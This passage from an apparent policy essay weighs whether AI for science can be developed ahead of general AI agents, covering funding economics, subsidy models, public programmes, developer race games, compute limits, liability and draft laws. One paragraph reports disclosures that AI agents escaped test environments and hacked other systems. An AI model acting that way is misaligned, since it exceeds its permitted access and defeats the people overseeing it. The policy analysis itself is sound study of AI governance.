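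A company that funds research can also change its priorities. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google rushed out a rival, Bard, whose poor start wiped more than $100 billion off Google's market value. Google then merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of catching up. Cao says Google, OpenAI and Anthropic still put programming, sales and larger models ahead of science. He says the need to keep the Gemini model competitive squeezes long-term research at Google. Cao's start-up competes with these companies, so he has an interest in saying this, but Microsoft's drift away from domain-specific systems fits the same pattern.

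General assistants may also earn too little profit to fund much research. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 but an operating loss of $567 million in the third, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. During a quarter like that, investors are funding both the assistants and the research.

The larger difficulty for science-first ordering is that the products it would hold back subsidize the science. A company that stopped improving its general agents would gradually lose customers to rivals that kept improving theirs, and would then have less money for science. It could keep selling its existing assistants, but they would have to stay attractive for as long as the delay lasted.

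### Science that pays for itself

Science companies are more likely to succeed if they sell something customers already need. CuspAI, which uses AI to design materials, develops some for its own projects but has focused on making them to order for large companies. Its co-founder Chad Edwards told Fortune (2025) that it had looked for partners "with clear problems and a clear route to market". Periodic Labs is helping a chip manufacturer whose products overheat, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Cao thinks companies can already sell intermediate results, such as drug targets and molecular structures, long before AI makes major discoveries on its own.

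Orders like these largely avoid the question of who gets paid, because the customer agrees on a price for solving its own problem. Automation may also shorten the wait. The founder of Matwings says its protein-design platform has cut development from 2–5 years to 2–6 months, according to 金. A factory enzyme can go on sale much sooner than a drug, which must first pass clinical trials.

金 reports that scientific AI usually takes five to ten years to go from laboratory to market, and that ordinary venture capital funds have trouble waiting that long. In China, state investment funds and large industrial companies are therefore becoming the field's main source of money. An investor who wanted a return of 20% a year on Periodic's $300 million would need it to grow to about $750 million after five years or $1.9 billion after ten, whereas an assistant starts earning subscription revenue in its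 first month.

Selling to industry can also lead a science company towards general agents. Periodic trains custom agents for the chip manufacturer that help engineers interpret their experimental data. These agents may be narrow, but customers who like them will probably ask for ones that can also order parts, write reports and plan the next project. Gwern's economic argument for agents applies equally to these customers.

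### Where leading scientists went in 2026

Several of the people best placed to choose between science and general AI changed jobs in 2026. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left after 27 years at the company to start Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. They announced it on 5 August as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit, according to its law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2026). By 2 December it had 43 staff and had raised $1.2 billion from two lead investors, several other firms and more than 200 individuals, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun.

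Discovery Loop is good evidence that a company can raise a great deal of money for automated research without selling an assistant, but much weaker evidence for science-first ordering. The company plans to have AI agents propose experiments, run thousands of them at once and learn from the results. In Jacobs and Dean's launch announcement, Dean said the founders would begin with machine-learning research and be "our own first customers". Better medicines and cheaper solar energy would come later. Starting with machine learning makes commercial sense because the experiments run on computers and give quick results, but machine-learning research is also the most likely to bring general agents closer.

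General AI also subsidizes Discovery Loop. Alphabet, which owns Google, is investing in the company and supplying it with cloud computing, according to 华尔街见闻's *Jeff Dean 27年Google生涯落幕，携三位顶尖科学家离职创业，Kavukcuoglu接棒Gemini 4*.

John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, a specialised scientific system, announced on 19 June that he was leaving Google DeepMind after nearly nine years to join Anthropic, whose main product is a general-purpose model (Singh, 2026, *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*). Noam Shazeer, who helped to lead work on Gemini, had left for OpenAI the day before (Constantin, 2026, *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*). Jumper may have wanted to use general models for biology, or he may have had other reasons. His choice is weak evidence about which kind of system does better research, but it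 does show that a general AI company can recruit the people a science company would want most.

In August, Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day and became its chair and Google's chief scientist. 虎嗅's history of DeepMind says that he would devote himself entirely to Isomorphic Labs, a drug design company, which is hard to reconcile with his job at Google. If he does spend most of his time on drug design, Google's most prominent advocate of AI for science will have less control over its general models, which Koray Kavukcuoglu now leads.

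According to 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, Hassabis told the Wall Street Journal in October that he expected AGI within two to three years, and he repeated DeepMind's original plan to solve intelligence first. He did not call for delaying general AI in that interview. He did argue that curing serious diseases would do more than anything else to make the public accept advanced AI. A company that accepted this argument would have a commercial reason to invest in medicine even if medicine earned little, because cures would help it sell its other products.

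## Steering with grants, computing power and public programmes

If selling science pays less than selling assistants, governments and foundations can make up some of the difference. By 2026 the United States, Britain, the European Union and China all had public programmes for AI in research. These programmes can pay for more science, but putting science first also requires them to change which kind of AI developers build. Economists study this problem in the theory of directed technical change, which explains how prices, market size and policy determine which technologies people research.

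### How profit directs research

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, built a model for climate policy that can be adapted to AI. The economy has a clean sector and a dirty one, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels. Each year, researchers choose which sector's machines to improve, and they go where they expect more profit. For AI, specialised research systems can take the place of the clean technology, and general-purpose models that of the dirty one. The return to research on specialised systems (s), relative to research on general models (g), is then

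(η_s/η_g) × (p_s/p_g)^(1/(1−α)) × (L_s/L_g) × (A_s/A_g)

Here η is the chance that a research project succeeds, p is the price of a sector's output, L is the number of people working in the sector, and A is the level its technology has already reached. The exponent contains α, which measures how heavily production relies on machines.

The price effect favours the weaker technology, because its output is scarce and therefore expensive. The market-size effect favours the sector with more workers, since an inventor can sell better machines to all of them. The productivity effect favours the stronger technology, because researchers build on what already exists.

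There is good evidence that prices redirect inventors. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion and other economists studied car-industry patents across 80 countries. Companies that faced higher fuel prices tended to patent more electric, hybrid and hydrogen technology and less combustion-engine technology. Companies also tended to continue with the kind of technology they had worked on before.

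Which effect is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution (ε), which measures how readily buyers switch between two products when their relative price changes. If ε is above 1, the products are substitutes, and the market-size and productivity effects together outweigh the price effect. Research then goes to whichever technology is already ahead, increasing its lead. A temporary subsidy for the technology that is behind can therefore have a permanent effect if it lasts until that technology takes the lead.

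### A subsidy for specialised systems

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that α is 1/3, ε is 2.5, projects in both sectors are equally likely to succeed, and a technology improves by 50% a year when all the researchers work on it. Specialised systems start at a quarter of the level of general models. The price effect is then 4, and the market-size and productivity effects are each 1/4. Their product is 1/4, so research on general models pays four times as much as research on specialised systems, and every researcher chooses general models.

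To reverse that choice, a funder has to more than quadruple the profits from research on specialised systems, which takes a subsidy of just over 300%. All the researchers then switch, general models stop improving, and the necessary subsidy shrinks each year.

| Year | Specialised technology, as a share of general | Smallest subsidy that works, as a share of profits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 300% |
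| 2 | 38% | 167% |
| 3 | 56% | 78% |
| 4 | 84% | 19% |
| 5 | 127% | none |

After four years the funder can stop paying, and researchers will stay with specialised systems because these will by then earn more. If the funder starts a year later, however, general models will have improved by another 50%, the first year's subsidy will have to exceed 500%, and the programme will last five years. Acemoglu and colleagues find that delay costs more when the two technologies are closer substitutes.

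With α at 1/3, a temporary subsidy is enough only if ε is at least 1.5. Between 1 and 1.5, the subsidy still shifts research permanently, but use of the dirty product keeps growing, so the climate version of the model requires permanent regulation. Below 1, the two products are complements, and a temporary subsidy has no lasting effect on where researchers work. Unlike with pollution, much of the danger from general AI agents depends on how capable they become. A lasting shift of research would slow their development even if use of existing models kept growing.

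For AI as a whole, ε is probably well below 2.5. A drug company can choose between a specialised toxicity model and one adapted from a general model, as TxGemma's results showed. But someone who wants an assistant to answer email will not accept a weather model, however cheap it is. Even within science, Codreanu and colleagues concluded that language models and specialised models are complements. If they are right, subsidising specialised models would make general models more valuable to scientists, which is the opposite of what the funder wanted.

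Acemoglu and colleagues also assume that each technology builds only on its own past advances, which they consider realistic for energy because better fossil-fuel technology does little for renewables. Their results still hold if the two technologies borrow somewhat from each other, provided that the clean one can eventually advance largely on its own. AlphaFold could probably do that, but TxGemma began as a general language model, so its successors will depend on progress in general models.

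### When scientists spend the subsidy on general models

The funder in the example rewards the developers of specialised systems directly. Many real programmes instead give money to scientists, who decide what to buy with it.

Suppose a research team expects to earn $25 million by improving specialised systems and $100 million by improving general models. If scientists spend the whole subsidy on specialised systems, the subsidy has to exceed $75 million per team to change the team's choice. If they spend a share x of it on general models, improving those models also becomes more profitable, and the subsidy has to exceed 75/(1 − 2x) million dollars per team.

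| Share spent on general models | Subsidy needed per team |
|---|---|
| 0% | $75 million |
| 10% | $94 million |
| 25% | $150 million |
| 40% | $375 million |
| 50% or more | no amount is enough |

If the funder budgeted $80 million per team and scientists spent a quarter of it on general models, a team would earn $85 million from specialised systems and $120 million from general ones, so it would stay with general models. These would improve by 50% over the year, partly with the funder's money, and the gap between the two technologies would grow from fourfold to sixfold.

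This calculation probably exaggerates how much the diverted money speeds up general AI. It gives a dollar the same effect on a team working on general models as on one working on specialised systems, but general developers have so many other customers that scientists' grants hardly change what they earn. If the diverted money had no effect on general developers, the funder would need $100 million per team with 25% diverted and $150 million with 50% diverted. The main drawback of diversion would then be that specialised systems lose the money.

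Funders can reduce the loss by paying only for specialised systems, or by offering computing time only for training them. Such rules hinder some research, because a biologist who needs help with code may get more from a general model than from another protein predictor.

### The Genesis Mission

The largest public programme is the American Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) covers 278 newly selected projects and commitments from more than 15 federal agencies. The stated aim is to double the country's research and development output. According to Liu's *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (2026), the administration has also presented the programme as part of a technological competition with China.

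The money funds almost every kind of AI for research. Agencies will combine health records with chemical monitoring data to look for causes of chronic disease, build automated laboratories that run experiments, and train foundation models for designing roads and buildings. NASA will use "agentic AI" on more than 150 petabytes of space data. The Department of War and the nuclear weapons agency will use agentic workflows to design and test weapon components faster.

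*Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Washington think tank IFP, points out that off-the-shelf language models will not be enough for the US Department of Energy's goals, many of which require purpose-built models. But the Genesis Mission also brings general models into the laboratories. The department's *U.S. Department of Energy Announces More Than $800 Million in Partner Commitments* (2026) says that the partners' contributions include computing credits and access to foundational AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA are among the organisations that have signed agreements with the department.

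Through these contributions, the companies in effect subsidise their own general models. A scientist who has free credits for a general model has less reason to buy a specialised one. In return, according to IFP, the partners benefit from the department's data, expertise and facilities, which could help them improve their general models. 季 reports that the Peking University mathematician Weinan E sees a wider change in American strategy. In his view, the United States first concentrated on specialised models such as AlphaFold, and since Genesis its technology companies have turned to stronger general models and robotic laboratories. The companies had strong commercial reasons to do that anyway, so Genesis may not have caused the change.

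One of the programme's challenges would speed up general AI directly. The Department of Energy plans to use AI to design far more efficient chips, partly for AI computing. In the break-even model, cheaper computing for everyone raises b, the pace of general AI. Another challenge aims to detect biological threats early and design countermeasures sooner. This is protective technology, so it would raise a, the pace of safety work.

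It is unclear how much of the $5 billion is new. IFP found that most of the programme's earlier funding came from the Department of Energy's regular budget. For 2027 the administration requested $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers while proposing to cut the department's Office of Science by 13%, to $7.1 billion, according to FedScoop. That cut of about $1.1 billion is almost as large as the supercomputer request. When IFP wrote, the House of Representatives had signalled it would leave out the $1.2 billion, and the Senate was still considering it.

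### Britain's strategy and ARIA

Britain is spending much less, but it directs some of its support to specialised systems. The UK government's *AI for Science Strategy* (2025) assigns up to £137 million of the £2 billion that the government plans to invest in AI between 2026 and 2030. In mid-2025 the government offered researchers enough computing time to train leading narrow models. A Cambridge team used it for MACE, a materials model, and an Imperial College team used it for Nightingale AI, a health model. These awards are close to the restricted subsidy in the example, because researchers could not spend them on chatbot subscriptions.

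The government will also let selected projects use most of its AI supercomputing capacity for two weeks, up to 1.4 million chip-hours. At an assumed $3 an hour, that would be worth about $4 million, less than a third of what OpenAI's agents used on Navier–Stokes and other problems.

Other parts of the strategy support more general systems. The government plans to explore ways for researchers to use general-purpose AI tools safely. It is also working with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, which has invited proposals for "AI scientists". The government describes these systems as covering the whole process of producing scientific knowledge, which would require much more agency than MACE has. ARIA and the investment firm Pillar VC also run a fellowship that places AI specialists in research laboratories.

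The strategy's stated objectives are to develop leading capability in AI-driven science and to keep Britain's position as a scientific leader. It addresses safety through research integrity, biological security and a planned framework for deploying AI scientists. These measures concern how scientists should use the systems, and none would delay the development of general agents. The UK government is also paying to advance AI itself, having separately offered up to £40 million over six years for a Fundamental AI Research Lab, along with computing time worth tens of millions of pounds.

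### The European Union's RAISE

The European Union's Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) programme combines the use of AI in other fields with research on AI itself. The European Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025) calls these "AI in science" and "science for AI". The pilot has a budget of €108 million. Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception* (2025) lists planned grants of €30 million for foundation models in fields such as materials science and climate, €32 million for laboratory automation, €30 million for doctoral training and €28 million for research networks. These total €120 million, €12 million more than the pilot's budget.

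A further €600 million from the same research budget will help pay for AI gigafactories, large computing centres that can train general models as easily as scientific ones. The European Commission has also committed €70 million to large multimodal models at the frontier of AI. Through its *Apply AI* call, which pilots the "science for AI" side, it is asking a group of leading institutes to set an agenda for reaching the next frontier of AI within five years. Europe is therefore subsidising both sectors in Acemoglu's model, which changes their relative return very little.

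The Commission has a longer-term idea that resembles science-first ordering. Liviu Stirbat, who heads its unit for AI in science, has described a future project on physics-based or science-based AI that would go beyond large language models. He wants Europe to be ready to lead the next generation of AI instead of chasing the current one. A successful project might draw researchers towards more specialised systems, but Stirbat's reason for it was competition, which was also the reason for most of the strategy.

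The money will also arrive slowly. Many of the projects may not start until 2028 or 2029, according to Science|Business. Delays especially harm a plan to develop some technologies before others, because the subsidy needed grows every year that general models pull further ahead. Nathan Benaich, an AI investor, told the publication that European investments in AI were always 10 to 100 times too small.

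RAISE, like Genesis, now accepts help from AI companies. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) reports initial pledges from Google DeepMind, Mistral, Nvidia and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, among others. Contributors have to show support for science beyond their direct commercial interests, but they can offer access to advanced AI models as part of their contribution.

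### China and the foundations

China's spending is harder to add up. Zhang Zheng says that domestic money for scientific AI goes mainly through special programmes and individual research projects, while foreign money is concentrated in companies that build autonomous laboratories. E describes the national approach as building a shared platform, then applying it in particular industries. The platform includes scientific papers, databases, software, computing power and automated equipment. One of its services, which reviews literature and suggests research directions, has more than 4.5 million users, and a materials centre in Yibin is said to have made development a hundred times more efficient.

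Much of this infrastructure would help specialised systems. But E worries most about China's general models, so following his advice would mean investing more in those. He judges the strategy by whether China can keep up with the United States, and does not consider the order in which dangerous systems arrive.

Foundations often work alongside these public programmes. Renaissance Philanthropy is helping the British government find and review proposals for new scientific datasets, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation is supporting RAISE. LawZero's donors, by contrast, are paying for a particular kind of AI on safety grounds.

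The main aims of the American, British and European announcements are more productive research, economic growth and an advantage over other countries. They do not present AI for science as a way to delay general agents. A programme could still change which of the two arrives first, even if nobody planned it, but officials with these aims have no reason to turn down a general agent that does better science.

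### Adding science

Public funding has produced useful datasets. Since 1971 researchers around the world have deposited protein structures in the Protein Data Bank, a free archive that held 172,816 of them by 2020. DeepMind used it to train AlphaFold. The British government argues that materials science, fluid dynamics and neuroscience have no equivalent of AlphaFold because they lack a comparable archive. A private company would have had little reason to pay for the Protein Data Bank, since competitors could have used it for free.

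Even successful databases can struggle for money. The Brussels Times' *EU invests €65m to bolster key biotech data amid funding vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that some depend on fragmented, short-term grants. The Commission has set aside €65 million for important ones, including €19 million for GENCODE, which catalogues genes. Britain plans to collect the results of failed experiments. Scientists seldom publish these, but models can learn from them what does not work.

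Subsidies add less where companies are already investing. IFP, a think tank, says that industry leads in scientific AI models and is moving into autonomous laboratories. It therefore advises the Department of Energy to keep producing datasets with its particle accelerators and other large instruments, and to be selective about other work.

An open dataset does not favour specialised systems for long, because general agents can search it and their developers can train on it. In the model, better data for both sectors raises A_s and A_g together and leaves their ratio roughly unchanged. The data still speeds up science, which may be reason enough to pay for it.

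### Delaying agents

In Acemoglu's model, the number of researchers is fixed, so a subsidy for clean technology slows dirty technology by drawing researchers away from it. The supply of people and money for AI is not fixed. Britain, for example, aims to start training at least 1,000 doctoral researchers in AI and science over five years. Most of them would not otherwise have worked at OpenAI, and some may go there afterwards. A grant programme can therefore produce many specialised systems without slowing work on general agents.

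A large enough programme could outbid general AI developers for chips and researchers, but the current ones are far too small. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of spending, about $190 million a day, the $5 billion for Genesis would last 26 days. If a pound is worth $1.30 and a euro $1.15, Britain's £137 million would last about 22 hours and the RAISE pilot's budget about 16 hours. The governments will spread these sums over several years. IFP puts industry's investment in new AI data centres at over $100 billion, at least 20 times the Genesis commitments.

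In the break-even model, a subsidy that produces no delay (d = 0) improves safety only if it speeds up safety work by a larger proportion than general AI. A programme that paid mainly for interpretability, vaccines and secure software might meet this condition. One that pays for better AI chips and spreads general models through laboratories could, even if it helped to cure many diseases, easily fail to meet it.

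Acemoglu and colleagues find that the best climate policy combines a research subsidy, which steers inventors, with a carbon tax, which reduces pollution in the meantime. Public AI programmes provide something like the subsidy but nothing like the tax. Companies can still sell a more capable general agent as soon as it is ready, and scientists can often use their grants to buy it.

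## Restricting general agents when developers and states compete

A law that made general agents costly to build could work like the carbon tax in Acemoglu's model. Whether it would work depends on who has to obey it. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between building general agents and limiting themselves to research systems. The payoffs are invented, and A's is listed first in each pair.

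| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A gets one more by building: 4 instead of 3 if B restrains itself, and 2 instead of 1 if B builds. The same is true for B, so both build and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if neither built. AI companies describe their position in much the same way. Bengio said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026) that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but say they are locked in a race.

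Now suppose that liability for harm costs anyone who builds 1.5.

| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| A builds | 2.5, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Restraint is now better whatever the other developer does, and any cost above 1 would have the same effect. But if only A's country imposes the cost, B still gains by building, so A restrains and gets 1 while B gets 4. Without the law, A would have got 2, so a country that expects this has a reason not to legislate first.

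A country can also apply its law to every developer that sells there, including those based abroad. If B's cost were proportional to the share of its business in A's country, B would change its decision only when that share exceeded two-thirds.

Restraint can survive without a law if the developers face the same choice repeatedly. A developer that breaks the agreement gains 1 in that round but loses 1 in every later round if the other responds by building too. Keeping the agreement is therefore worthwhile if each round has at least a 50% chance of being followed by another. Quick detection matters because the required chance rises to 71% if the breach goes unnoticed for an extra round. If the first developer to build gained a permanent lead, there might be no later round in which to punish it.

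The payoffs also depend on what developers believe. Aguirre argues that AGI would take power from whoever built it. A developer who agreed might value building alone at only 2.5, even without a law. Mutual restraint and mutual building would then both be stable, because neither developer would gain by being the only one to change course. The developers would need reassurance about each other more than penalties.

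### Aguirre's limits on computing power

Aguirre would combine liability with a hard limit on computing power, which is much easier to measure than intelligence. Companies would report the computation used by any model that takes more than 10^25 operations to train or more than 10^18 operations a second to run. In early 2025, the second figure corresponded very roughly to 100 of NVIDIA's newest chips, which together cost about $5 million. Companies would start by reporting quarterly estimates and eventually have to attach a cryptographic record of the computation to each output.

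Governments would also forbid any model that used more than 10^27 operations in total or 10^20 per second. By the same rough conversion, the per-second limit corresponds to 10,000 chips costing $500 million. A system running at that speed would reach the total limit in about four months.

Enforcement would rely on the small number of companies that supply AI chips. Only ASML makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures the great majority of them, and NVIDIA and a few others design them. These companies could build in security features like those that let Apple lock a stolen phone. A regulator could then license a chip for a fixed amount of computation, after which it would stop working until the regulator renewed the licence. The companies could also make chips that connect only to others on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster.

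The regulator could check where a chip was by timing its reply to a signed message. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second would prove that the chip was less than 150 kilometres away.

These limits would not affect AlphaFold. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, a common outside estimate, then AlphaFold took about 2 × 10^20 and could have used five million times as much without exceeding the limits.

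The speed limit might also permit many general agents. OpenAI's agents produced about 300 billion tokens over 88 hours while working on Navier–Stokes and other problems. If the model used 80 billion parameters for each token, as Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 does, and performed two operations per parameter, the agents averaged about 1.5 × 10^17 operations a second, less than a six-hundredth of the limit. The real figure was probably higher, because this estimate leaves out the text the agents read and OpenAI's model may be much larger. But even 100 times as much computation would have been within the limit. A government would therefore have to rely mainly on the training limit to restrict a group of agents like this one.

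A fixed limit on training computation also weakens as methods improve. Aguirre cites a study in which image-recognition systems needed 2.5 times less computation each year to reach the same performance. If general models improved at that rate, the limit would have to fall nearly a hundredfold in five years, to about 10^25 operations, to keep their abilities from growing. Hardware also gets cheaper, so the rules would cover ever smaller clusters. Aguirre accepts that computation might eventually become a poor guide to capability, and that governments would then have to regulate capabilities or risks directly.

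### Liability that rises with danger

Aguirre would base liability on a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence. A developer whose system was high in all three would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if nobody can prove carelessness. Courts already apply this standard to people who use explosives or keep wild animals. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the full amount from any of the companies responsible, and the companies would divide the cost among themselves. Executives could face criminal charges in some cases, and judges could order a company to stop training or running a system before it did any harm.

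A developer could avoid strict liability, and face the ordinary fault-based standard instead, by showing that its system was small, weak, narrow, passive or reliably controlled. Aguirre's examples are a trustworthy personal assistant of limited ability, a driverless car, and a capable general system that mostly can't act on its own. Each lacks one of the three properties, and a system that lacked two would qualify more easily. Licensing would follow, with requirements ranging from notifying the regulator to proving quantitative safety guarantees before development began.

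Aguirre's scheme puts the burden of proof on the developer, which bears the higher liability until it proves that its system is passive. A general model is often easy to turn into an agent, so a regulator who instead had to prove that a system was dangerous could spend years in court while the developer kept selling it.

But no company can pay more than it owns. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but a company worth $1 trillion would lose at most that trillion, so its expected loss is only $10 billion. Liability therefore deters ordinary accidents much better than it deters the catastrophes that motivate science-first ordering. Aguirre agrees that liability is the wrong tool for preventing large-scale risks in the long run. He wants to start with it because legislators could clarify it quickly, whereas the EU's AI Act took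 about three and a half years from proposal to law.

### Three test cases

A law meant to put science first has to restrict general agents and leave research systems alone. AlphaFold is easy to classify, but a mathematics model is harder if a company made it by training a general-purpose model further on proofs and shows customers only answers written in Lean. A third case is a general agent that plans cancer experiments, orders the chemicals and operates the laboratory's robots.

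Aguirre's rules would treat AlphaFold more lightly and subject the laboratory agent to strict liability, however good its purpose. The mathematics model's treatment would depend on how hard it was to recover its general abilities. Restricting its answers to Lean limits what customers can do, but anyone who stole the model could remove the restriction. Aguirre wants regulators to assume that people will strip any removable safeguard from a widely available model, so a downloadable version would probably not qualify for lighter treatment.

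### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a much stricter American bill on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency sets safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

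*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

The broad-performance definition requires generality and intelligence but not autonomy. AlphaFold would be legal because it does only one thing. The mathematics model would probably be illegal if the general model underneath it performed at human level, since a developer could easily restore the missing abilities. LawZero's predictor would probably be illegal too if it ever matched people across many fields, even though its designers want it to have no goals and take no actions. The bill would therefore rule out one of the two main designs for putting science first.

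The bill would also ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. The first, quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. A university could break the law by running a downloaded copy of such a system.

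Reason opposes the bill, but its main objection relies on the sponsors' own announcement in September that current models could already automate research to build smarter AI. If that is right, the bill would outlaw the leading companies' general models, including those that proved the year's famous theorems. The sponsors might reply that the bill is meant to stop those companies, but people who want AI developed for science first would still lose the best systems for mathematics along with the AI office assistants.

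In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. Such a bill would fit science-first ordering much better. Under it, a laboratory could use AI to study cancer but not to speed up AI research, which does the most to raise b in the break-even model. Discovery Loop would have to start with a field other than machine learning.

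It would be hard to separate AI research from other computing. A coding agent that can run a biologist's experiments can often run a machine-learning researcher's too, so the law would probably have to regulate what people did with the agent. Casar pointed to the larger bill as a model for how the ban would work, but according to Reason, that bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it.

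### Definitions by size and by purpose

Legislators can classify AI systems by the computation used to train them, which avoids having to judge their capabilities. A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, defines an advanced AI system as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, according to Congress Docket. AlphaFold is far below this threshold. The mathematics model would cross it only if the law counted the computation used to train the general model it came from. If the law didn't count that computation, a company could train a small model to imitate a large one and sell most of the large model's ability in a system that took far less computation to train. The bill's separate definition of superintelligence includes long-term autonomous operation, so it is closer to Aguirre's definition than the one in the Sanders–Casar bill is.

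The EU's AI Act regulates models according to their generality, size and purpose. It defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and presumes that such a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. AlphaFold is too narrow to count as general-purpose. But the Act exempts any model, however capable, that a developer builds and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". It also excludes research and testing before a product goes on sale, except for tests in real-world conditions.

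A commercial agent does not become exempt when a laboratory buys it, because its developer also built it for other uses. But a company that built an equally capable agent only for research would have a good argument that the Act did not apply. The same would be true of the mathematics model. The exemption protects science based on why a developer built a system, even though the danger depends mostly on what the system can do.

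OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers thought the research exemption placed such tests outside the Act. The European Commission could cite the rule about real-world conditions in reply, since the agents reached computers that were not part of any test.

Aguirre also complains that the Act restricts the deployment of AGI in Europe without preventing anyone from developing it, and that enforcement against American companies is weak. The Commission's powers have grown since he wrote. From August 2026 it could restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, 3% of a year's turnover is about $2 billion. A company that expected a general agent to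 earn much more than that might pay the fine, so losing access to European customers would probably be the greater threat.

### Draft treaties

Draft treaties have the same definition problem, and they also have to be acceptable to countries that don't trust each other. Aguirre endorses *A Narrow Path*, a plan that would put all frontier AI development under one international body and rely on outright prohibitions. He thinks it would take even more political will than his own proposal.

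In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, but an international body could make exceptions in fields it considered safe, such as driverless cars and medical technology. AlphaFold would not need an exception, because its training used about a five-thousandth of that many operations. A model derived from GPT-4 would need one, and the body would have to decide whether mathematics was a safe field, since better mathematics can also improve AI.

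Exceptions for whole fields could let in general agents. An agent that can run a cancer laboratory would qualify for a medical exception, even though it can do many other things. The international body would therefore have to examine each system as well as its stated use.

| Rule | AlphaFold | Mathematics model made from a general one | General agent in a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's liability | Lighter | Lighter if its general abilities are hard to recover | Strict |
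| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Legal | Probably illegal if the original model is at human level | Illegal if it is at human level or has a precursor trait |
| S. 2938's size threshold | Not covered | Depends on whether the original training counts | Covered above 10^26 operations |
| EU AI Act | Not general-purpose | Possibly exempt if built only for research | Covered if sold for general use |
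| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft | Legal | Needs an exception if the original model is above the limit | Needs an exception if above the limit |

None of the rules restricts AlphaFold, so legislators could protect specialised science with little argument by setting a generous size threshold. The rules differ on whether to restrict the mathematics model, and the models behind the proofs of 2026 were even more general. Any law strict enough to hold back general agents would probably restrict those models too, unless it allowed them to run under supervision. A licence could let a named laboratory use a general model on approved problems, with no internet access and a record of everything the model does. The model would still be dangerous if stolen, and officials would have to refuse licences to companies that had merely relabelled their office agents.

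### The United States and China

If one country restricts general agents, developers in every other country can still build them. Aguirre thinks that at least the United States and China would first have to decide, each for its own reasons, not to build superintelligence. They could then sign an agreement that let each check the other's compliance. He points out that armies have not created genetically engineered soldiers, although doing so is probably possible. But such soldiers have few uses outside war, which makes them much easier to give up than general agents, which are also expected to increase scientific output and do everyday tasks such as answering email.

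China's largest data centres have much less computing power than those in the US. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than NVIDIA, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. If capacity were the only limit, a training run that took Colossus 2 a month would take Horinger about 14 months.

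That overstates how far behind Chinese developers are. They can spread work over several sites and copy methods that the leaders had to discover. The best Chinese models were some months behind the leading American ones. E's complaint that Chinese general models trail on mathematical reasoning is consistent with a gap of that size.

The gap in computing power between the United States and China makes some agreements harder to reach. A freeze on computing capacity at current levels would preserve the American advantage permanently, so China would have little reason to accept it. A common limit on training would bind American companies first and let Chinese companies catch up. Chinese officials would presumably prefer this limit, but many American officials would see it as giving away their lead.

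An exemption for science would make compliance harder to check. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity without knowing what the chips are doing. If large scientific models were exempt, inspectors would also need to know whether a data centre was training a weather model or a general agent. Aguirre's proposed hardware could help by producing cryptographic proof of the code, data and computation used in a training run. Countries would still have to trust the chips and might not want to reveal data about their medicines or weapons.

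### Whether the leader should wait

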